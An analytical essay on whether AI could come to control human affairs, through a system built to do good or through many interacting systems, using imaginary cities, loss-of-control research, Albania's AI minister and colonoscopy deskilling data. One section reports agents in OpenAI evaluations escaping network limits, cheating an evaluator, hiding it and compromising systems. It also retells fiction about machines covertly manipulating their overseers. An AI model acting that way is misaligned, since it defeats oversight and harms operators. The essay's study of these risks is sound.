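# Whether AI could come to control human affairs by benign design or by emergence from networked systems

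## What the question asks and what counts as control

Artificial intelligence (AI) might come to control human affairs in at least two ways. One is benign design, in which people build a system to run some part of life with the aim of benefiting those it affects, whether or not it succeeds. Another is emergence, in which many separately built systems interact and together settle matters that nobody assigned to them. An emergent effect is one that arises from the interaction of several systems and that nobody specified in any of them.

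Two imaginary cities show the difference. In the first, the council puts a single AI system in charge of traffic and the yearly budget, with the instruction to serve the residents. The system times the signals, closes streets and divides money among schools, clinics and road repairs, and the council signs what it proposes. In the second, nobody puts an AI system in charge, but landlords and shops use pricing software, delivery firms and commuters use routing software, and employers screen applicants with hiring software. The routing software sends traffic past some shops and away from others. Rents change with the traffic, the hiring software marks down applicants with long commutes, people move, and tax receipts shift as they do. The council still votes on a budget, but by then the software has largely determined which roads are full and which districts have money. Both cities could end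 up with the same congested street and closed clinic, but only in the first would these result from an instruction to an AI system.

### Models, agents and networks

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules a programmer writes. It takes an input, such as a question or a traffic count, and returns an output, such as a paragraph or a forecast. Its developer is the organisation that builds and trains it.

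An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions with tools. Chatbots respond to questions or instructions, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Agents differ in how much they may do unsupervised. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a position paper, argues against developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. It argues that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit because they leave people some control.

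Agents built on the same model can differ greatly because of their configuration, which is the instructions, settings and permissions the operator gives them. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. One city's operator may let a traffic agent suggest signal timings to an engineer, while another city's operator may let the agent change the signals itself. Outsiders rarely see the configuration, so a driver waiting at a red light cannot tell whether an engineer or the agent set the signal.

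A network is several agents or algorithms whose outputs become one another's inputs, directly or through a market or platform. The systems in the second city never send each other messages, but they form a network because each takes in rents, traffic counts and addresses that the others have helped to change. In *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) warn that agents can evolve unpredictably, interact with other agents and operate beyond meaningful human control. They say the European Union's AI Act only partly addresses the resulting risks.

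### Influence, dependence and control

Influence is any effect an AI system has on what people believe, choose or do. This definition is very broad, so a weather forecast that leads people to carry umbrellas counts as influence. Dependence is reliance on a system that people could not give up without losing a good deal of money, time or skill. A hospital depends on its backup generator, although the generator does not decide anyone's treatment. Control is influence that decides outcomes in some domain and that the people affected cannot readily override or reverse.

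Three tests follow from that definition. The decision test is whether an outcome follows from the system's output without a person making a real choice. The override test is whether the people affected can set aside a particular decision in time for it to help them. The reversal test is whether they can later end the arrangement by going back to the old method, changing to another, or doing without. An arrangement counts as control when the system decides and people cannot readily override its decisions or end the arrangement. This is a matter of degree, because hardly anything is strictly irreversible and an override that takes a lawsuit and three years is a weak one.

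An override can also exist only on paper. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that a military command may formally keep a human "in the loop" while its officers defer to a flawed recommendation, especially under time pressure or when nobody is sure who has the authority to step in. They cite an American commander, Major General William Taylor, who consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. Taylor chose to ask and was free to ignore the answer, so his case is one of influence rather than control, but it suggests how a habit of deferring could make an override useless. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do (its "intrinsic variety") from what it will actually do (its "effective variety"). A council that may reject the AI's budget but never has would score well on intrinsic variety and badly on effective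 variety.

Timing also matters. Chin and colleagues describe mechanisms that respond only at intervals to something that changes all the time, such as elections held every few years when opinion shifts daily. A council that reviews its traffic system once a year likewise responds only at intervals to software that retimes the signals every minute.

Dependence matters to the reversal test because it makes going back harder. The payments company Klarna reported that its customer-service assistant, which OpenAI built, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. Klarna slowed its hiring. Then service worsened, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could go back because there were still people who knew how to do the work, which may not always be true. Chin and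 colleagues cite three randomised trials in which participants worked on fraction problems or reading passages with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then took away without warning. In the fraction task, these participants then solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% among people who had never had the assistant. This shows that performance dropped when the assistant was removed, but it doesn't prove a lasting loss of skill. Still, a city whose last traffic engineer had retired would face a more severe version of the same problem.

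### Four familiar systems

A thermostat passes the decision test in a small way, because it decides minute by minute whether the heating runs. Anyone in the room can turn the dial, and the owner can remove the device. Chin and colleagues also use the thermostat as an example, noting that a person chose its temperature range and that it has no goals of its own to set. If a landlord locks the thermostat, the tenant can no longer override the temperature, and she cannot reverse the arrangement short of moving out. The device is the same as before, but the landlord now controls how warm she is.

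When a navigation app suggests a route, the driver can ignore it or delete the app, so the app influences the driver rather than controlling them, though drivers who have forgotten the way depend on it somewhat. But if most drivers take a suggested route down a side street, the app largely determines how many cars pass the houses there, and the residents cannot overrule software they may not even use. They can still ask the council for a barrier or a one-way sign, though that is slow. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level of their goals. Here, the same app leaves the driver in charge of the journey but gives residents little say over their own road.

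Credit scoring comes closer to control. When a lender lets the score decide an application, the applicant cannot change the result and may get much the same score at the next lender. When a loan officer treats the score as one factor among several and sometimes lends despite a low one, the score is only an influence. The result of the decision test therefore depends on how the lender sets up the system, which the applicant seldom sees. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India issued draft guidance that includes something like the other two tests. According to the Hindustan Times, it calls for regulated firms to classify their models by autonomy and by the actions the models can take, and to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch. The bank would control the switch, and a borrower whom the model turns down would have no access to it.

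Financial markets are an awkward case because they pass all three tests for control over people, and did so long before computers existed. Prices decide whether a firm can borrow and what a pension will buy, no ordinary participant can override them, and nobody can readily undo an economy's reliance on markets. An essay from the Internet Governance Project accepts that markets control people but does not present this as alarming. It distinguishes an individual's control over its own needs from the control that arises when many people's actions depend on one another and produce laws, languages, institutions and the price system. The essay argues that this social control is human, although no single person directs it, and that AI is "just one recent manifestation" of it. Public policy sits above both kinds of control as a slow feedback mechanism. When enough people dislike what the social system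 produces, and their institutions allow it, they act together to change it.

If that is right, the second city is nothing new in kind. The essay does grant that digital technology can increase the scope and scale of social control while affecting public policy only weakly. A sceptical reader could draw the opposite conclusion from this, because a feedback mechanism corrects less if it stays as slow as it was while the thing it corrects gets faster and wider.

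### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues say that people are in control when they can choose goals that are plausibly within reach and would not come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner has not controlled the draw, because luck is not reliable. Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which may be a person, a company or a loose group such as a research community. Whatever the entity uses to reach its goals is a "system".

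A system reaches goals by running a control loop. It senses the relevant part of the world, some part of it maps those readings to a decision, and it intervenes. Then it senses again, and the new reading includes the effect of the last intervention. In the first city, the loop consists of counting cars, choosing signal timings, changing the signals, and counting cars again.

Control requires more than a feedback loop. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formalised a further requirement, that a regulator must keep essential variables within acceptable values while disturbances act on the environment. It can do this only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances, which is Ashby's law of requisite variety. A heating system too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues add that the parts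 of a system must work towards compatible goals, so a delivery firm has lost control of its parcels if the driver is stealing them. They also say the controlling entity must be able to set goals and later change them.

People can lose any of these things to quite modest software. In 2023 a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, gave out harmful advice, which damages the sensing stage for anyone trying to get well. Courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may be unable to check it all. Humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. The paper's main claim is therefore that individuals and groups can lose degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, meaning a system that outdoes people at nearly everything, and that this has been possible for a long time.

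This notion is broader than the one the three tests pick out. A court buried in fabricated evidence has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense because it can no longer reliably establish facts, even though no system controls it by deciding its cases. Chin and colleagues accept that a broken thermostat or a skid on a wet road also counts as a loss of control, and add that people often regain control once someone fixes the fault. They leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two residents of the same city could disagree about whether they had lost control. This looseness does little harm when someone is finding out what went wrong in a particular case, but the claim that AI has come to control human affairs needs a stricter definition.

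Suppose an AI runs a city well, giving residents short journeys and good clinics year after year. Under Chin and colleagues' requirement that people be able to re-set their goals, getting what they want does not show that the residents are in control. If they would have no way to get trams should they come to prefer them, they have lost control even before anyone thinks of trams. This is close to the political idea of domination, in which power counts even while its holder leaves people alone. Fiction has often featured a robot that overrides humanity in order to protect it. A commentary from the United Nations University traces the danger in such stories to an objective detached from human judgement and consent, and adds that today's agents are far from those extremes.

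Some social theorists would reject the whole inquiry. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that people can disturb a political system from outside but cannot command it, and that control over such systems was always a fantasy. If no council ever controlled a city, AI cannot take that control away. Chin and colleagues reply that the proposed alternatives, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, come very close to what control means in practice. The three tests require even less, only that the council could once cancel a road closure and now cannot, even if it never steered the city well.

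### The UN panel's definition

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prompted the brief. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment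 and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a loss of control, and the description fits for some days. The Hindustan Times reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. By the three tests, the agents decided what happened on certain machines for a while, then people stopped them and no lasting arrangement resulted. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and says that halting these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

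The panel's three verbs roughly match the three tests, but they concern people's control over a machine, while the tests concern people's control over outcomes. In the second city, each operator can direct, constrain and switch off its own pricing, routing or hiring software, so by the panel's definition nobody has lost control, yet the residents cannot change what the software jointly produces. The first city can also fall outside the definition. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between ordinary mistakes, which greater competence can often reduce, and misalignment, in which a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. A city AI that does exactly what the council asked, and does it well, shows neither fault. The definition does fit an escaped agent.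 Russell warns that such events "could easily occur in financial markets", but this is so far a hypothesis, and it is a different worry from the power that markets already have over people.

### Control by an AI and control through one

The landlord with the locked thermostat controls the tenant's temperature through a device. Control through an AI works the same way. A person or organisation sets the system's goals and can change or stop it, while the people affected cannot. Under control by an AI, nobody can readily change or stop the system, including its developer and operator. The two can be distinguished by applying the override and reversal tests both to the people affected and to those who build and run the system. If the mayor of the first city can rewrite the instruction and the residents cannot, the mayor controls the traffic through the AI. If the mayor approves whatever the system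 proposes because nobody in the town hall can work out an alternative any more, the city has moved a good way towards control by the AI, possibly with no change to the software. The second city is harder to classify. Each operator controls its own system, but none controls the combined result. This is closer to control by AI systems than through them, though it is the combination that binds the residents.

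Some writers deny that control by an AI is possible. The Internet Governance Project's essay argues that machines have no values, that people set their objectives, and that they have an on-off switch. Even when an autonomous weapon selects and kills a target without a human making the final decision, the essay says, humans built the weapon and wrote the target profile, and they remain responsible. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is also unpersuaded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, but it grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Chin and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to treat an AI as an entity with goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious. The UN panel holds that the July agents collectively pursued a goal their developers had not assigned.

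Much of this dispute is about whether the agents wanted anything, but the tests do not depend on that. OpenAI had not stopped them by 13 July, whether or not they wanted anything. The part of the sceptics' case that matters here is the factual claim that there was an on-off switch. There was one, but for about a week nobody knew that it was time to use it. The sceptics' argument about responsibility is stronger, since OpenAI chose the exam, ran the agents and built the network that failed to contain them.

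*UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (The National, 2026) quotes Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, on both dangers: "the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed". Her first point concerns control through AI. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that the United States holds 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Her second point concerns control by AI. Reducing one danger can increase the other. A developer that could make its systems obey perfectly would have removed the danger of control by them, but nobody would be better placed to control other people through them.

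How control came about also affects who is responsible for it and how it could be undone. The first city has a council that gave the instruction and a developer that built the system, and courts have begun to assign liability on that basis. In a case about the AI-written overviews in Google's search results, a German court held that a company that designs, trains, operates and manages a system is liable for damage from new statements the system generates. In the second city, every firm can truthfully reply that its software did the job it was bought to do. Rewriting the instruction or removing the system might be enough to repair the first city. In the second, switching off one landlord's pricing software would probably change little, because the other systems would go on reacting to one another. The council would have to act on what connects them, such as rents, road access and hiring rules.

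## How systems built to do good could come to govern people

Rewriting the instruction would repair the first city only while the council still had the authority to rewrite it and the knowledge to write a better one. An old worry about helpful machines is that people would give up both willingly, because the machine was so good at its job. For any one domain, such as a city's traffic or a hospital's diagnoses, the worry can take the form of an argument:

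1. The makers build a system with the aim of benefiting the people it affects.
2. The system makes better decisions in the domain than people do.
3. People therefore give it authority over those decisions.
4. Over time, people lose the skill or the means to take the decisions back.
5. So the system controls the domain.

According to the delegation argument, a system controls a domain once people have given it authority there and can no longer withdraw it. The argument holds whatever the makers intended, so a system built by swindlers would gain control in the same way. Good intentions matter because people hand over more authority to a system that seems to be on their side, and watch it less closely. The system does not have to do the job better, so long as people believe that it does or find it cheaper.

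The argument covers one domain at a time. It does not show whether many such handovers could add up to a general loss of human control, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

### Aiming at people's good

People who sincerely want to build a beneficial machine can still give it the wrong goal. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the best-known warning about this in the journal *Science* in 1960. He argued that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with afterwards, they had better be certain that the purpose they gave it matches what they really want. He expected trouble partly because a fast machine may finish acting before people understand what it is doing.

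Suppose a council tells its traffic system to shorten the average journey, and the system does so by sending lorries past a primary school. The council meant something more like "make it easier to get about without making anywhere horrible to live", but it didn't say so. A councillor who notices the lorries can have the instruction changed within a week, but Wiener's warning concerns cases where people can't change the instruction.

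In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in a small town with a single, harmless-sounding directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They cook, clean and drive. Then they forbid whatever might injure somebody, including most tools and sports, and they treat unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. The townspeople end up sitting with their hands folded because they are allowed to do nothing else. The robots' inventor had built them to prevent war, and had protected the directive so that nobody could ever turn them to fighting. When he sees the result and tries to stop them, he fails because of that protection.

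Although a story is not evidence about real machines, this one shows a weakness in the idea of benign design. The inventor made the directive unalterable *because* he meant well. A maker who is sure of his own good intentions has a reason to prevent anyone from changing the system, since they might misuse it, but this also stops people who want to correct it. The robots also apply the inventor's idea of harm, and nobody in the town has a say in it. A system meant to benefit people can therefore produce a result that those people would refuse if anyone asked them.

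### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system authority, at least in name, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of the cabinet in charge of overseeing all public procurement (Tirana Times, 2025). Rama said that bribes, threats and favouritism would not work on it and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". He had a strong political reason to promise this, because he had won that year's election by promising to take Albania into the European Union by 2030, and fighting corruption is one of the Union's main demands (Ta Nea, *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό*, 2026). In a January 2026 interview quoted by Ta Nea, Rama said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, and that fair dealing is hard in "a country of cousins".

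Rama claimed that Diella had no relatives among the bidders, not that it could judge a bid for a road contract better than an experienced official. This is not quite the reason assumed in the delegation argument. People may hand decisions to a machine because they distrust one another, whether or not it decides well.

Diella appears to have much less power than its title suggests. It began as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later raised it to ministerial rank. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the president's decree made Rama himself directly responsible for Diella, and that the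 opposition objected to this arrangement. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* noted at the time that nobody had made clear how much human oversight there would be. Diella's first speech to parliament included the line "I am not here to replace people, but to help them", as quoted in Citizen Digital's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026). Experts cited by The Free Press Journal say that Diella works as a chatbot within the government's online services and does not make decisions on its own.

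If those experts are right, people kept the authority over tenders and Diella received only a title, so it fails the decision test and controls nothing. If officials began to follow its advice, that would be control through an AI, and Rama would be answerable for it.

Diella's first year went badly for reasons that had little to do with its judgement. Shehu (2026) reported in February, in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, had sued the government. She accepts that she signed a contract for the assistant on the portal but says she never agreed to play a minister, and she wants a million euros in compensation. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead. The government says the claim has no legal basis.

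A more awkward problem for the government is that AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on the first anniversary. The suspect tenders did not include the building of Diella, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. But prosecutors suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. No court has yet tested these allegations. Still, they show the limit of Rama's reasoning, because the people that the software depends on can take bribes even if the software cannot. If Diella did rank bids, whoever set its criteria could favour a relative, and a losing bidder would find that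 harder to detect than a cash bribe.

Rama has not given up on Diella. On 25 September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. Those goals are much vaguer than tenders free of corruption.

A less conspicuous use of AI in the same government may be a better test of the delegation argument. Albania also uses AI to translate EU law and to align its own legislation with it (Brojka, 2026, *AI in public Procurement*). Officials who check every draft still decide the wording of Albanian law, but if they began adopting drafts unread, the system would decide it, even though no decree had appointed it to do so.

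### Deciding better, and losing the skill

Medicine offers firmer evidence on whether machines decide better than people and whether people lose the skill to work without them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. These trials compared doctors using the software with doctors working alone, so they don't show that the software would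 do better by itself.

Budzyń and colleagues studied how the doctors performed when the software was off. They used records from four Polish centres that had joined a trial of the software late in 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined at random whether the software was switched on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years' experience on average.

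Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, with the software off, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the doctors had worked with AI.

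But this was an observational study, and other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Hurried doctors would presumably miss more, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check this directly.

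The pattern of the losses also raises doubts. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Centres that started with higher rates also lost more. The best doctors may have had the most skill to lose, but unusually good results also tend to fall back towards the average later, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the larger falls. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are too rare for a study of this size to show much about them.

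The same data bear on whether the software decides better than people. The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it was, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already grown worse through using it. This is possible, but with about 700 patients in each group, the gap between 25.3% and 22.4% could be chance, and a heavier workload would have lowered both figures. The study does establish that the answer depends on which people the software is compared with, because a system can outperform doctors who have come to rely on it without outperforming the same doctors before they used it.

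This finding points the same way as the trials with fraction problems, but it only partly supports the claim that people lose the skill to take decisions back. The Polish doctors still did colonoscopies when the software was off. A loss of six points would be serious for the patients whose adenomas they missed, but it would not force a hospital to keep the software. Nor did anyone measure whether the doctors recovered. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible, when they work without it. If so, a few months without it might restore most of what they had lost. Doctors who had trained with the software from the start and never learned to work without it would find it much harder to gain the skill, but the study included no such doctors.

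### Losing the means

People can also lose control of their affairs while keeping the skill to run them. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, one for each region. Human managers are free to ignore the Machines' advice. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small failures, such as surplus steel and a canal that is behind schedule, and suspects that members of a society opposed to the Machines are disobeying them to discredit them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines have already allowed for the disobedience. They cause the failures deliberately, making them just large enough to cost their opponents their influential jobs, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without the Machines.

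Every manager in the story can set aside every recommendation, so the override test, applied to one decision at a time, would find nothing wrong. Yet the outcome stays where the Machines want it, because they adjust for human disobedience much as a thermostat turns up the heat when someone opens a window. To find this out, the managers would have had to ask whether their refusals changed the final outcome, and the Machines had decided not to tell them, to spare their pride.

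Nobody has built anything like Asimov's Machines, which in the story predict human behaviour almost perfectly. A milder form of control would not need that ability. If the first city's council reopens a street that the traffic system had closed, the system can retime the surrounding signals until hardly any cars use the street. It might do so only because the council had told it to keep traffic off that route.

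### Why a friendly AI might still be a master

A more radical objection to control by benevolent AI is that people would lose something even if they never regretted it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued this in 2023, drawing on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom in the republican tradition of political philosophy.

Pettit holds that people are free when nobody dominates them. By his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider allows it, so it is not free.

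The first city's AI meets two of the three parts of the definition. It has the capacity to interfere, because it can close streets, and it interferes in choices that residents are in a position to make, such as how to get to work. Whether it dominates them therefore depends on whether its interference is arbitrary. For Pettit, interference is arbitrary when someone can interfere at will and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people themselves understand them. In later work he calls such interference "uncontrolled". A democratic state interferes with its citizens when it taxes them or sets speed limits, but its laws need not dominate them if they can contest its decisions effectively.

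Sparrow argues that a benevolent AI could interfere arbitrarily even if it acted only for people's good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The dictator respects people's interests, but nothing makes him do so, and he could stop. Pettit says much the same about paternalism. If I act on my own reading of your interests and discount your own reading, I dominate you, even if mine is better.

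Sparrow then considers a friendly AI that asks people what they want and does it. He grants that this idea has some merit and that AI can often serve as a tool for carrying out people's goals, but he thinks consultation is not enough. Citizens can live freely under a government partly because they can overthrow it as a last resort. A superintelligence, as those who worry about it describe it, could defeat any attempt to overthrow it, so it would keep consulting people only for as long as it chose to.

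Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence that was unable to want anything bad for people, and doubts that such a machine would count as a genuine agent. He also points out that fixing its motives would make any mistake in them permanent, which is what happened to Williamson's inventor. He then applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People could not do this with a superintelligence, and would have good reason to flatter it, much as pets please their owners to get fed. Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop the research.

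Unlike the delegation argument, Sparrow's does not require people to lose any skill or the AI ever to use its power, because domination consists in the capacity to interfere. A superintelligence that did nothing for a century would still dominate humanity, though it would not control anything in the sense used here. But Sparrow's argument requires a machine that people could not remove, which the delegation argument does not. He takes this assumption from the literature on superintelligence, and says he struggles to form an opinion on how likely such a machine is.

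### The reply from optimal freedom

The philosopher Morgan Luck replied to Sparrow's argument in the same journal, *AI & Society*. Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) restates the argument in three premises: we should want to be free; if we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us; and if we should not want anything to dominate us, we should not want a friendly super-intelligent AI to exist.

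Luck first asks whether the same reasoning would show that we should not want God to exist. He takes God to be at least as powerful, knowing and good as the AI, and argues that each of Sparrow's points applies to God too. God's goodness would not give people control over God, and people could not overthrow God and could hardly meet God as equals. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should be glad if there is no God, and anyone who would like God to exist must reject one of its premises. This objection has force only for people who would like God to exist, because a consistent republican could accept the conclusion about God as well. Some atheists do say that they would resent a heavenly ruler, however kind.

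In his stronger reply, Luck disputes the premise that we should want to be free, or at least as free as possible. He describes two futures in which a friendly AI helps humanity transform itself, and humanity grows decadent and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity wipes out or subjugates all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck judges the second future better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. He infers that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something could still dominate us for the right reasons. In support, he notes that most people accept that parents should have power over their children that the children do not control. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing this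 power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

This is a good reply because Luck concedes that a friendly AI would dominate us, instead of calling domination something nicer, but denies that this settles whether it would be bad. The example of the aliens is also hard to dismiss. If the only way to stop an atrocity is to overpower the people about to commit it, few of us would want them to stay free to do it.

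The argument supports less than it might seem to, however. In the example, the choice is between an AI that dominates humanity and a humanity that dominates or kills everyone else. An AI running a city's traffic or a health service would instead be overriding residents for their own good, or for the convenience of other residents, and elections and courts already exist to settle such conflicts. The comparison with parents is also imperfect. Parents lose power as a child grows up, and courts can take a child away from parents who abuse it, but people would never outgrow a superintelligence, and it would answer to nobody. Luck himself says that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he does not argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

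Luck's second future goes well because he stipulates that its AI has the right reasons. Anyone deciding whether to build such an AI would need to know that it did, and would face Wiener's difficulty with no chance to correct a mistake. Luck himself says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. His reply therefore shows that domination by an AI could be worth accepting in some circumstances, but it gives no way to tell beforehand whether those circumstances hold.

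### Systems that people can dismiss

Both arguments depend on people being unable to get rid of the system. If they can dismiss it, and know that they can, they control its power over them, so that power is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense. On that reading, a traffic system that residents could vote out next month would not dominate them, even if it closed many streets. Sparrow's argument would not apply to it either, because it could not resist removal.

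Much depends on who can dismiss the system. A council may be able to cancel the contract on thirty days' notice, while a resident on a side street can only write letters. In Albania, Rama answers for Diella, and voters can remove him. That would be little help to a firm that lost a contract this year because officials followed a bad recommendation. The firm would need a right to appeal the decision. The alleged kidnapping of the entrepreneur suggests how much that right can matter, since somebody apparently found his appeals enough of an obstacle to threaten his life over them.

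The power to dismiss a whole system also does little for people who have a complaint about only part of it. Suppose the traffic system serves nine in ten residents very well and makes life miserable for the rest. The council will keep it, and would be foolish to scrap it over one street. The remaining tenth can then be under a power they cannot contest, although the city could end it at any time. A working procedure for challenging the closure of a particular street would help them more than the thirty-day notice clause.

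Dismissal can become unrealistic without any change in the contract. A worker may be legally free to resign, but if the mine is the only employer in the valley, the mine owner has a good deal of arbitrary power over him. A council is in a similar position if replacing its traffic system would take three years and half its budget. The cost can grow a little each year as staff leave and other departments build software around the system, without anyone deciding to make the arrangement permanent. The delegation argument could therefore succeed with quite ordinary technology, without superintelligence, if the cost of replacing it rose beyond what the council could pay.

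While the system is running well, it is hard to know whether that has happened. The trial revealed the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate only because it switched the software off on randomly chosen days. A council that never runs its junctions without the AI has no such comparison, and might believe for years that it could remove the system when it no longer could.

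## How separate AI systems produce results nobody designed

A council that loses control of a traffic system can still look up who bought it and what they told it to do. In the second imaginary city, landlords, shops, employers and delivery firms each run their own software, and no such record exists for the combined result because nobody ordered it. Separate programs can produce results like this in several ways, the simplest of which needs no artificial intelligence.

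### What counts as emergent

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and that nobody could deduce from the parts individually. The taxonomy they use is broad enough to include a mechanical watch, whose wheels together show the time although no single wheel does. But the watchmaker intended that, so it is not emergent in the narrower sense of a result that nobody specified. To check whether a result comes from interaction, one can ask whether it would disappear if the systems were disconnected but otherwise unchanged.

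An emergent result, in the sense used here, comes from separate systems acting together. It may be obvious to anybody who can see all the systems at once, while a result that astonishes everyone may come from one line in one program. Emergence also differs from malfunction, in which a part fails to do what its maker specified. If a faulty sensor makes routing software send lorries to a closed bridge, replacing the sensor fixes the problem, but in an emergent case every part may pass its own inspection. Researchers also call a skill "emergent" when a model acquires it in training although nobody aimed for it, as when a model trained to predict text turns out to be able to translate. This is a different sense of the word, because the model keeps the skill when it runs alone.

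Darius and colleagues say the work closest to theirs is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) by Hammond and colleagues, which sorts many risks of systems made up of several AI agents into simple categories. Darius and colleagues rely mainly on scenarios, such as an electricity grid in which trading programs follow one another into the same trades. Pricing offers firmer evidence because sellers already let programs set prices, and economists can calculate what a competitive price would be.

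### Two programs and one book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a standard text on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, for $2,198,177.95.

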